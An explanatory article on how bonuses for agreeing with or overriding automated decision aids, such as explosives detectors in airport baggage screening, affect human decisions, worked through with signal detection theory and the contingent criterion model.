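# Paying people to agree or disagree with automation, and what it does to their decisions

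## What does it mean to reward agreement with automation, and how is decision quality measured?

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation before they make a decision. Doctors get software readings of scans, judges get risk scores for defendants, and airport security staff get red frames on X-ray images of luggage. The person keeps the final say. People often follow bad recommendations and ignore good ones, even though the arrangement in theory combines two sources of information. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent decades studying why. One possible reason is pay, in a broad sense that includes ratings, audits and blame. If an employer rewards staff for going along with the aid, or for catching its errors, that reward can conflict with the goal of getting the answer right.

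The cleanest setting for studying this is a detection task. A signal, such as a tumour, a weapon or a fraudulent payment, is either present or absent. The aid outputs "signal" or "no signal", and the person then makes their own yes-or-no decision.

### Pay rules for a baggage screener

At some airports the X-ray machine runs an explosives detection system, which puts a red frame around any part of the image that might contain explosives. The screener inspects the image and either clears the bag or sends it to a second search, where a colleague swabs it for traces or opens it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that current machines flag 75–90% of explosives and give false alarms on 6–20% of bags. Sending every flagged bag to a second search can clog the checkpoint, so some countries ask the screener to use the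 image to dismiss false alarms but not true ones.

*Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a test in which professional screeners used a simulated aid that flagged 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags. Some of the targets were bare explosives, which have no detonator, battery or wires and tend to look like a harmless organic lump. The screeners dismissed about half of the aid's correct alarms for bare explosives.

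A manager who read that result might well decide to pay screeners for going along with the red frames. Suppose a screener earns 10 cents for every bag she judges correctly, so her pay depends only on the truth about the bag. The manager could add 4 cents whenever her answer matches the aid's, and this bonus would depend only on the aid's output. Or the manager could add 4 cents whenever she disagrees with the aid and is right, which would depend on both the aid's output and the truth.

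Four bonuses of this kind come up in research and at work. An *agreement bonus* pays for giving the same answer as the aid, correct or not. An *override bonus* pays for giving a different answer, correct or not. A *correct-override bonus* pays for differing only when the person turns out to be right. An *independence bonus* pays for solving the case oneself and getting it right, even if the answer ends up matching the aid's. Added to 10 cents for accuracy, a 4-cent bonus of each type gives these totals, in cents per bag (the last row adds a fine instead):

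| Pay rule | Agrees, right | Agrees, wrong | Disagrees, right | Disagrees, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Plus agreement bonus | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Plus override bonus | 10 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Plus correct-override bonus | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Plus independence bonus | 14 if she solved it herself, otherwise 10 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Plus fine for a wrong override | 10 | 0 | 10 | −4 |

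The 10-cent difference between a correct and an incorrect answer in the top row is the *value of being right*, written Δ. Only two of the four columns are possible for any single bag. If the aid is right, the screener can agree and be right or disagree and be wrong. If the aid is wrong, she can agree and be wrong or disagree and be right. Under the agreement bonus, she therefore earns 10 cents for correcting the aid's mistake and 4 cents for agreeing with the mistake.

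The independence bonus comes from *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025). Its rationale is that examining a case properly takes time and attention, while accepting the aid's answer takes almost none. A perfectly rational person who is paid only for accuracy may therefore accept the aid's answer even when their own judgement would be a little better, because the small gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. The bonus is meant to compensate for that effort, but paying it requires knowing whether the person did the work. This was easy in the experiment, since participants chose explicitly between accepting the recommendation and solving the case. It would be harder at a checkpoint, where a screener who studied the bag and one who only glanced at the red frame press the same button.

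The fine in the last row is a simplified version of a model in McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). Their example is a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation. If the defendant then commits a crime, the judge gets into more trouble than if the algorithm had recommended release. This can happen without a formal bonus scheme, through fear of an audit or a public backlash, or through a private dislike of losses measured against the recommended option. The fine works like a bonus for agreeing and being right, because under either rule a correct decision earns 14 cents more than a wrong one when the aid is right, and 10 cents more when the aid is wrong.

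Agreement is practical to reward because it is easy to count from a log of the aid's outputs and the screener's answers. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing what was in each bag, which checkpoint staff usually never learn because the bags that screeners clear go onto the plane unopened. Real threats are also so rare that screeners would get almost no feedback from them. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, many airports address this by projecting pre-recorded images of threats onto real bags and recording whether the screener responds. Even with those projections and covert tests, CASRA estimates that only 1–2% of images contain real or simulated explosives. An employer without such test items can easily pay for agreement but has almost no way to pay for accuracy.

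### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Testing whether any of these bonuses improves decisions requires a measure of decision quality that doesn't rise merely because people say "yes" more often. The standard measure comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty that dates from the 1940s.

There are four possible outcomes. Sending a bag with a bomb to the second search is a *hit*, and clearing it is a *miss*. Sending a harmless bag to the second search is a *false alarm*, and clearing it is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of bombs the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags it flags. Either rate alone is close to useless. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) points out that someone who answered "target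 present" to everything would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that looking at a bag gives the screener a certain strength of evidence for a threat. Bags with bombs produce stronger evidence on average, but the strength varies from bag to bag because images are cluttered and perception is noisy. This variation can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves, one for bags with bombs (the signal distribution) and one for bags without (the noise distribution). Where the curves overlap, the screener cannot tell for sure which one a bag came from. She has to pick a *cutoff*, a strength of evidence above which she answers "signal", and she will make some errors on both sides of it.

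The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates give the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The calculation works for people and machines alike. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the simulated aid processed 534 test images and produced these counts:

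| | Bomb in the bag | No bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the bag | 48 hits | 32 false alarms |
| Aid stays silent | 16 misses | 438 correct rejections |

The aid's hit rate is 48/64, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 32/470, or 6.8%. Since z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.068) = −1.49, its d′ is 0.67 + 1.49 = 2.16. The experimenters placed the frames by hand, so these counts don't come from actual bell curves. But Meyer and Kuchar (2020) note in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that any pair of rates corresponds to exactly one combination of sensitivity and cutoff, so it is fair to compare the aid with a human on the same scale.

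The cutoff comes from the same two numbers. Measured from the midpoint between the curves, it is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the aid, that is −½ (0.67 − 1.49) = 0.41. A positive value means that the detector is biased towards "no signal". The *likelihood-ratio* form of the cutoff, written β, is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at that point. Since ln β = c × d′, which is 0.88 here, β is about 2.4. A bag with a bomb is therefore about 2.4 times as likely as a bag without one to produce evidence that only just triggers the aid. But bags without bombs are about seven times as common here, so such evidence still comes from a harmless bag about three times in four.

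### Where the cutoff should go, and what pay can do to it

For a person working without an aid, the best cutoff depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula. With p for the share of cases that contain a signal and V for the value of each outcome,

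β* = (1 − p)/p × (V of a correct rejection − V of a false alarm) / (V of a hit − V of a miss)

Of the 534 bags above, 12% held bombs. If a screener earns 10 cents for every right answer of either kind, the second fraction is 10/10, so β* = 470/64, or about 7.3. If she is as sensitive as the aid, her best cutoff is ln 7.3 / 2.16 = 0.92, much stricter than the aid's 0.41. The aid's cutoff would be best for someone who considered a missed bomb about three times as bad as a false alarm.

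The same formula shows that paying equally for every correct answer can lead a screener to miss most bombs. If 1% of bags contain bombs, which is closer to checkpoint conditions, and each correct answer still earns 10 cents, β* is 99. The cutoff that maximizes this screener's expected pay is then so strict that she would catch only about 15% of the bombs. A sensible accuracy scheme therefore has to pay more for a hit than for a correct rejection, or charge more for a miss than for a false alarm.

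Changing those amounts moves the cutoff along the line but leaves the two curves where they were. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case with a d′ of 1 in which a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. With signals and noise equally common, the best cutoff moves from 0 to −0.69. The hit rate rises from 69% to 88% and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 58%, but d′ stays at 1 because the pay doesn't make signals any easier to tell from noise. The total share of right answers drops from 69% to 65%, which is worthwhile if misses really are twice as bad.

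People also tend to move their cutoff less than the money warrants. In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The ideal cutoff was −0.4, but participants without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged −0.13, about a third of the way from neutral to the ideal.

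One complication is effort. The theory takes d′ as given, but a screener who looks for ten seconds will usually see more than one who looks for two, and pay can get people to look longer. Holstein and colleagues cite work by Stone and Ziebart in which pay tied to performance led people to take longer, examine more information and choose more accurately than people whose rewards were random. So a bonus can raise d′ if it gets people to look harder. Its effect on which answer they give to the evidence they already have shows up only in the cutoff.

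The other complication is that d′ isn't perfectly immune to cutoff shifts in X-ray work. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners judge bags twice, once normally and once under instructions to be more liberal with "target present". Their d′ fell under the liberal instruction, although eye-tracking suggested that they were searching the images just as before. The likely culprit is the assumption that both bell curves are equally wide: some threats are obvious and others nearly invisible, so the signal curve is wider. A related measure, d_a, corrects for this:

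d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the noise curve divided by the width of the signal curve. In a second experiment with 124 security officers, they estimated s at about 0.5, and they recommend reporting d_a with that value alongside d′. If a bonus makes people say "signal" more often, a modest fall in d′ may be an artefact of the formula.

When an aid is added, an alarm makes a threat more likely and silence makes it less likely, so the ideal screener uses a lower cutoff after an alarm than after silence. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis of this situation assumes, among other things, that the operator's costs and benefits don't depend on the aid's output. Bonuses for agreeing with the aid or overriding it violate that assumption.

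### Compliance, reliance and predictive values

Researchers divide agreement with an aid into *compliance*, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm, and *reliance*, which is not acting when there is no alarm. A screener who always agrees with the aid sends every flagged bag to the second search (full compliance) and clears every unflagged bag (full reliance).

How much a person should do either depends on two properties of the aid. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) gives the formulas for both. The *positive predictive value* is the chance that a signal is present when there is an alarm (hits / (hits + false alarms)). The *negative predictive value* is the chance that no signal is present when there is no alarm (correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)). For the counts above, these values are 48/80 = 60%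 and 438/454 = 96%.

Both numbers depend heavily on how rare signals are. If the same aid, with the same d′ and cutoff, is used on a line where 1% of bags contain explosives, its positive predictive value drops from 60% to about 10%, so about nine alarms in ten are false. A screener who starts ignoring alarms (the "cry-wolf" effect) is right that most of them are false, but sending a flagged bag to a second search is still the better choice if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless search. That is presumably why Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, want operators to get clear instructions about alarms when the positive predictive value is below 50%. In CASRA's summary of the same research, the instruction is to send every flagged bag to the second search, which amounts to compulsory compliance.

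Left to themselves, the screeners in that study complied at rates close to the predictive value. They followed 28% and 32% of alarms from two aids whose alarms were right 30% of the time, and 48% of alarms from an aid whose alarms were right half the time. Such close matches don't necessarily reflect good calibration. Manzey and colleagues describe a habit called probability matching, in which people who learn that 80% of alarms are correct go along with about 80% of them. If they have no other information, that is a mistake. Following every alarm would make them right 80% of the time, while following a random 80% makes them right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The screeners also had the image, and they complied more with true alarms than with false ones, but their overall compliance rate doesn't measure how well they chose.

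Raw compliance is also a weak measure of the aid's influence because a screener who spots the bomb herself and sends the bag on counts as complying, even if she never noticed the red frame. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, dealt with this by also measuring each person's cutoff without the aid. Relative to that baseline, they defined compliance as the drop in the cutoff after an alarm and reliance as the rise after an all-clear. In theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative one. Among their 60 student participants, this held for compliance but not for reliance. When a quarter of the alarms were false, participants made no measurable use of the all-clears either, even though 90% of the all-clears were correct.

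### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Suppose the manager from the beginning looks only at how often each screener's answer matched the aid's. Four imaginary screeners work through the 534 bags with the aid described above:

| Screener | Agreement | Bombs found (of 64) | False alarms (of 470) | Right answers (of 534) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid every time | 100% | 48 | 32 | 486 | 2.2 |
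| Clears every bag unseen | 85% | 0 | 0 | 470 | none |
| Overrides 40 times, always rightly | 93% | 60 | 4 | 526 | 3.9 |
| Overrides 40 times, always wrongly | 93% | 36 | 60 | 446 | 1.3 |

The screener who always agrees with the aid adds nothing to it and misses 16 bombs. The one who clears every bag finds no bombs, yet she gets 88% of her answers right and agrees with the aid on the 85% of bags where it raises no alarm. An agreement bonus would pay the last two screeners the same amount because their agreement rates are identical, even though one is excellent and the other makes worse decisions than the aid would alone.

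Professional screeners show a milder form of the same pattern. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared certified screeners and students looking for guns and knives, half of each group with an aid and half without. The screeners with the aid complied with 76% of its alarms, of which 75% were correct, and relied on 96% of its all-clears. The researchers took the closeness of the first two figures as a sign that experts could judge the aid's reliability well. Yet the screeners' sensitivity was 2.33 with the aid and 2.29 without it, a difference well within chance for groups of 15. The students complied with only 58% of alarms and relied on 88% of all-clears, but their sensitivity was 1.49 with the aid and 1.15 without it. The students agreed with the aid less than the screeners did but benefited more, most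 likely because they had much more to learn from it.

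## How should a person combine their own judgement with an automated recommendation?

Suppose a screener finds a bag mildly suspicious, but the aid has raised no alarm. She should take the lack of an alarm into account, but how much depends on how good she and the aid are. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed what became the standard answer, the "contingent criterion model" ("criterion" is another word for cutoff). As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the aid gives its answer first, and the person then judges the evidence with a cutoff that depends on that answer. In the same year as the model was proposed, Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms where an automatic monitor alerts a human one.

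### One cutoff after an alarm and another after silence

The aid's answer changes the odds that a signal is present. In the airport experiment, the odds of a bomb are 64 to 470, or about 1 to 7, before the screener sees the aid's answer. They are 48 to 32, or 3 to 2, among flagged bags and 16 to 438, or about 1 to 27, among unflagged bags. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as often the aid gives that answer for signals as for noise, which is the odds form of Bayes' theorem.

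If every right answer earns the same, the screener should answer "signal" whenever her own evidence leaves a signal more likely than not. Her best β without the aid was 7.3. After an alarm it falls to 0.67, so she should send the bag on even if it looks slightly more likely to be harmless than not. If the aid stays silent, her best β rises to 27.

Meyer and Kuchar give the general formulas. H and F are the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate, p is again the share of cases with a signal, and U is the payoff ratio, the second fraction in the earlier formula for β*. The best cutoffs in likelihood-ratio form are

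β after an alarm = U × (1 − p)/p × F/H

β after silence = U × (1 − p)/p × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

Each cutoff lies at c = ln β / d′ on the person's own scale of evidence. A less sensitive person, with a lower d′, therefore has to move her cutoff further, because she needs a more extreme impression before her evidence outweighs the aid's.

Subtracting the logarithm of the first from that of the second gives the best *cutoff separation*:

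ln β after silence − ln β after an alarm = ln [H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H))]

Both p and U have dropped out, so the right distance between the cutoffs, in units of ln β, depends only on the aid. For the airport aid, that distance is 3.7, whoever uses it and however common bombs are.

The cutoffs still move with the base rate. On a line where 1% of bags hold bombs, her β of 99 would drop to 9 after an alarm and rise to about 370 after silence. So even after an alarm, under equal pay she should clear the bag unless her own evidence favours a bomb by at least nine to one. This matters in practice because even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*.

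An alarm and silence can also move the cutoff by different amounts. In Meyer and Kuchar's case where a false alarm costs half as much as a miss, the best cutoff for a person working without an aid is −0.69. With an aid that has a d′ of 1 and alarms fairly readily, the best cutoff is −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence. Silence moves it by 1.0 and an alarm by only 0.6, because when an aid alarms easily, its alarms are weaker evidence than its silence.

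The model also shows when overriding a good aid is sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) works through a single decision by a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0. One case in five is a signal, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The aid raises an alarm, which by itself would make a signal 72% likely. But the person's own observation is about 30 times more likely under noise than under a signal, and by itself would make a signal only 1% likely. Together, the alarm and the observation make a signal 8% likely. Rejecting the alarm has an expected value of +7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so the person should override the aid even though it is the better detector. In 8% of such cases there will be a signal, and the override will look negligent to anyone who knows only the outcome.

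### What the best possible pair achieves

The calculation is easier to follow in a simpler case, where signals and noise are equally common and every right answer earns the same. The person has a d′ of 1 and sets her cutoff midway between the two curves, so she is right 69.1% of the time alone. The aid is right 80% of the time on both signals and noise, which is a d′ of 1.68, and its errors are independent of hers.

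After an alarm, β is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and after silence it is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Since her d′ is 1, she should set her cutoff at ln β, which is −1.39 after an alarm and +1.39 after silence. She should therefore override the aid only when her own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than four to one.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the paper *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out how to get from the cutoffs to the results:

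aided hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c after an alarm) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c after silence)

aided false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c after an alarm) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c after silence)

Here d′ is the person's unaided sensitivity, and Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The hit rate is an average over the signals the aid caught and those it missed, weighted by how common each is. For this pair it is 0.8 × 0.970 + 0.2 × 0.188 = 0.814. The false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.812 + 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.186. The best joint accuracy is therefore 81.4%, and the aided d′ is z(0.814) − z(0.186), or 1.78. These figures are computed from the model, not measured in an experiment.

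The person is much more accurate with the aid than without it, but her judgement adds only 1.4 percentage points to the accuracy the aid would have alone. Over 1,000 cases, the aid makes 200 errors. She corrects about 38 of them and turns about 24 of its right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 14 correct answers. She agrees with the aid 94% of the time, and roughly four in ten of her overrides are mistakes even though she combines its recommendations with her own judgement correctly.

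### Why similar abilities combine best

Meyer and Kuchar, whose 2020 preprint became a conference paper in 2021, computed the best aided sensitivity for many combinations of person and aid. For each one they gave the person the ideal contingent cutoffs and then varied the aid's own cutoff until the pair did as well as it could. They also found a formula that comes close to the results:

best aided d′ ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

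The subscripts stand for the human and the aid. Without the last term, the formula would give the sensitivity of a pair that pooled everything each had seen. The last term accounts for the information lost because the aid outputs only "signal" or "no signal" and not how strong its evidence was. Meyer and Kuchar chose the 0.3 because it fits, rather than deriving it from theory, and the formula's values correlate at .998 with the computed ones.

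If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid passed on its full evidence. If the person's d′ is 1 and the aid's is 2, the computed best for the pair is about 2.06 (the formula gives 2.10), barely better than the aid alone. The formula is unreliable when one member's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's. It then puts the pair below its better member, which can't be right for an ideal user, who could ignore the weaker source.

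The override rates explain the pattern. The table gives the contingent cutoff model's results for a person with a d′ of 1 (69.1% correct alone) and four different aids, with equal base rates and payoffs:

| Aid's d′ | Aid alone | Best joint accuracy | Gain over the better of the two (points) | Aid's errors she corrects | Aid's right answers she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 70.5% | 1.4 | 54.0% | 18.4% |
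| 1.0 | 69.1% | 74.2% | 5.1 | 37.9% | 9.6% |
| 1.68 | 80.0% | 81.4% | 1.4 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 0.7 | 12.1% | 1.5% |

When the aid is much better than the person, she needs such strong evidence to justify overriding it that she rarely has it, so she accepts most of the aid's errors. When the aid is much worse, its answer should hardly change how much evidence she requires, so it changes few of her decisions. A second opinion is most useful when the two are closer in ability, because each is then often fairly sure in cases where the other is wrong.

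### The cost of giving the aid the wrong weight

These best cases all assume that the person gives the aid the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar also considered people who give it too little or too much weight, and so use a cutoff separation that is too small or too large. They divided this separation by the best one. A ratio of 0 means the person ignores the aid, 1 is ideal, and a very large ratio means the person in effect copies the aid every time.

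The accuracies below come from the same calculation for two pairs of person and aid. In the first pair, from the worked example, the aid is better. In the second, the person alone is right 84.1% of the time (a d′ of 2) and the aid 69.1%.

| Cutoff separation used ÷ best separation | Person 69.1%, aid 80.0% | Person 84.1%, aid 69.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 85.5% |
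| 1 | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Copies the aid | 80.0% | 69.1% |

In the first pair, the dangerous mistake is giving the aid too little weight. A person who uses half the ideal separation scores 79.2%, slightly worse than the aid would alone. She has to use about 60% of the ideal separation to match the aid. If she gives it too much weight, she loses at most the 1.4 points she could have added. In the second pair, too little weight is harmless, but three times the ideal weight makes her do worse than she would with no aid.

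If the person and the aid are equally good, trusting the aid too much or too little cannot make the pair less accurate than either alone. Ignoring the aid and copying it lead to the same accuracy, and everything in between is better. Meyer and Kuchar therefore warn designers about over- and undertrust mainly where the person's and the aid's sensitivities differ a lot, which is also where combining their judgements helps least.

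### What the model assumes

Meyer and Kuchar list six assumptions. Decisions are yes-or-no, and cases are independent over time. The evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and an alarm doesn't change these curves. Among cases with the same true state, the person's information is uncorrelated with the aid's. The person's payoffs match those of the whole system and don't depend on the aid's output.

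Some of these assumptions, such as equal sensitivity with and without an alarm, are mostly for convenience. An alarm may well make people look harder, and Meyer and Kuchar mention experimental data suggesting that sensitivity does differ. The formulas can handle that by using one d′ after an alarm and another when there is no alarm. The assumptions about payoffs matter more for anyone designing a bonus.

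The formulas give the cutoffs an organisation wants only if the person and the organisation want the same thing, because U is the payoff ratio of the person, who sets the cutoff. Suppose an organisation considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm but pays its staff equally for every right answer. In the worked example, the organisation would like cutoffs of −2.48 and 0.29. A rational employee would use −1.39 and 1.39, and would miss more signals than her employer wants. Both of her cutoffs are too high by ln 3, but the separation between them is right, which means she is using the aid correctly. More training on the aid therefore wouldn't help, and the organisation should instead change what she earns for hits and misses.

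The separation is right in that example because of the other assumption about payoffs. U is the same after an alarm and after silence, so it cancels out of the separation. If pay depends on whether she agrees with the aid, U has two different values, and even an ideal decision maker will use cutoffs that are too far apart or too close together.

### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

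The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is probably false in most workplaces. The screener and the explosives detection system both work from an X-ray of the same bag, and densely packed electronics can confuse both. Meyer and Kuchar say that the two will often receive correlated information and that their own estimates of the benefit are therefore probably too high.

In the worked example, if the noise in a person's evidence is independent of the noise in the aid's, her evidence still points to a signal on average when the aid misses one, by half a standard deviation. If the two have a correlation of 0.36, her evidence on those missed signals is neutral on average. She and the aid are each as accurate alone as before, but she can no longer contribute much where the aid goes wrong. Extending the model to this case gives a best joint accuracy of about 80.1%, down from 81.4%. To reach that,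 she would have to override the aid less often, moving her cutoffs from ±1.39 to about ±1.87. If she kept the cutoffs that are right for independent errors, the pair's accuracy would be just under the aid's own 80%.

Two people who are each right 69.1% of the time can differ greatly in how useful they are as checkers, depending on which cases they get right. The most useful checker is good at the cases the aid is bad at. Her errors would then be negatively correlated with the aid's, and she can add more than the independent model predicts.

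Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, varied whether the person and an automated alarm monitored dependent, partially independent or fully independent information. According to Bartlett and McCarley, this is one of several studies in which people moved their cutoffs in the right direction after the aid's answer, but by less than the model requires.

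The formula for the best aided d′ also assumes that someone has tuned the aid's cutoff for the person and aid together. Designers often tune an aid as if it decided alone. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest trace of smoke. People may learn to ignore it and end up less safe than with a less sensitive one. The researchers then tested two alerting thresholds in a simulated spell-checker with 47 participants. Which threshold led to fewer errors depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. For more able users working on easier passages, the more sensitive setting cut errors by 30%. Participants weren't significantly more likely to prefer the setting they did better with, so letting people choose their own setting may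 not solve the problem.

### Measuring underuse and overuse

The model provides two measures of how well someone uses an aid. The first is the ratio from the table above, the observed cutoff separation divided by the best separation. To find the two cutoffs, the experimenter groups the trials by the aid's answer and calculates the person's hit rate and false-alarm rate in each group. A ratio below 1 is underuse and a ratio above 1 is overuse. The second measure is the aided d′, calculated from all trials together and compared with the best d′ that the person and aid could reach together.

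Having both one's own judgement and an automated recommendation helps, as a 2019 experiment by Douer and Meyer shows. Students judged whether a rectangle came from a set of longer or shorter ones, with a red or green light as the aid. For one group, the rectangles alone allowed a d′ (a measure of how well the two sets can be told apart) of only 1. With an aid whose d′ was 2.3, this group reached a d′ of 2.0 instead of the possible 2.3. Their cutoffs for the two lights were 2.0 apart on the evidence scale, when they should have been 3.9 apart. In the model, halving the ideal separation is enough to lower d′ to about 2.1, so underuse of the aid accounts for most of the shortfall.

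Another group saw easier rectangles, which allowed a d′ of 2.3, and had an aid with a d′ of 1. These students separated their cutoffs by 0.7, exactly the ideal amount, but achieved a d′ of only 2.1. Telling them to trust the aid more or less wouldn't have helped. They may have judged lengths less precisely than the stimuli allowed, or let their cutoffs drift from trial to trial. The experiment didn't directly measure how well they could do alone, because every scored trial came with an aid.

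A proper evaluation therefore needs the person's result with the aid, the person's result without it, and the aid's result alone. Many comparisons leave out the last. In the worked example, a person who gives the aid half the ideal weight improves from 69.1% without it to 79.2% with it, which is still below the 80% the aid would have scored alone. *Leaving money on the table* reports that aided performance typically falls short of the best possible level and that the shortfall reflects a tendency to underuse the aid.

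Douer and Meyer also measure the share of variation in the person's answers that the aid's output does not explain. This is 0% for someone who copies the aid and 100% for someone whose answers are unrelated to it. The ideal user in the worked example would score about 33%. An employer could compute this score without knowing the correct answers, but, like an agreement rate, it does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

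Cutoff separation also has a weakness. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with the aid will make a person appear to use different cutoffs after its two answers, whether or not she really does. They describe a "coin flip" strategy, in which the person makes up her mind alone and, if the aid disagrees, picks one of the two answers at random. In the worked example, her cutoffs would appear to be 1.4 apart on the evidence scale, about half the ideal 2.8. But she would be right only 74.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for someone who really used cutoffs that far apart. An experimenter who looked only at the separation would call both of them moderate underusers.

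Accurate aids also leave very little data on the decisions that matter most. Bartlett and McCarley's aid was 93% reliable, so it made 7 errors in every 100 trials. One extra override among those 7 changes the person's apparent correction rate by 14 percentage points. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, each student had 50 scored trials per aid, of which 20 were signals. The better aid caught 87% of signals, so the hit rate after a green light was calculated from only two or three trials per student. If a student got all of them right, the formula would put the cutoff at minus infinity, and an experimenter would have to substitute a finite number.

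An ideal user with a d′ of 1 and an independent aid that is 93% accurate should correct one of the aid's errors about once in 800 trials, so researchers would need far more trials than an ordinary session contains to distinguish her from someone who copies the aid every time. A less reliable aid would produce more errors to study, but it would also deserve less trust, and people may behave differently with it than with the better one.

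## What would a bonus for agreeing or overriding do to an ideal decision maker?

An ideal screener who is paid only for right answers, at 10 cents each, uses the two cutoffs that make her right as often as possible. If her employer adds 4 cents whenever her answer matches the aid's, those cutoffs no longer earn her the most money, so she will move them. The standard contingent cutoff model can be used to calculate how far she moves them and how many right answers she loses. These results are derived from the model, not from experiments, and describe someone who knows all the probabilities and maximizes her pay.

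### From the pay rule to the cutoffs

Suppose a right answer is worth Δ more than a wrong one, for signals and noise alike, and the agreement bonus is b. After an alarm, agreeing means answering "signal". The four outcomes then pay:

- hit: Δ + b
- miss: 0
- false alarm: b
- correct rejection: Δ

The formula for the best cutoff that Douer and Meyer use has a separate place for each of these values, so they can go straight into the payoff ratio U:

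U after an alarm = (Δ − b) / (Δ + b)

After silence, agreeing means answering "no signal". A hit now pays Δ, a miss b, a false alarm 0 and a correct rejection Δ + b, which gives the inverse:

U after silence = (Δ + b) / (Δ − b)

Without the bonus, both ratios are 1. Since β is proportional to U, the bonus multiplies β by (Δ − b)/(Δ + b) after an alarm and by the inverse after silence. On the logarithmic scale, one cutoff drops by ln[(Δ + b)/(Δ − b)] and the other rises by the same amount, so the cutoff separation grows by

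2 ln[(Δ + b) / (Δ − b)]

An override bonus of the same size instead raises the cutoff after an alarm, lowers it after silence, and shrinks the separation between the two cutoffs by the same amount.

With 10 cents for accuracy and 4 cents for agreement, the ratio is 14/6, or 2.33. After an alarm, a screener earns more on average by answering "signal" if the chance of a signal is above 30%, rather than above 50%. At exactly 30%, both answers earn her an average of 7 cents. Answering "signal" earns an average of 3 cents for accuracy plus a certain 4 cents for agreeing, while answering "no signal" earns an average of 7 cents for accuracy.

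The size of the shift in ln β doesn't depend on how common signals are or how good the aid is. Locke and Robinson note that the effects of base rates and payoffs on the best cutoff add up, and a bonus is one more term in the sum. A less sensitive person moves her cutoffs further along her own scale of evidence for the same bonus.

For the airport screener, the 4-cent agreement bonus lowers her best β after an alarm from 0.67 to 0.29 and raises it after silence from 27 to 64. If she is as sensitive as the aid, she finds 20% of the bombs it misses, down from 33%, and sends on 31% of the harmless bags it flags, up from 19%. Her correct answers fall only from about 510 to 508 out of 534, because she also makes fewer mistakes on the bags where the aid is right.

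### When she stops using her own evidence, and when she stops using the aid

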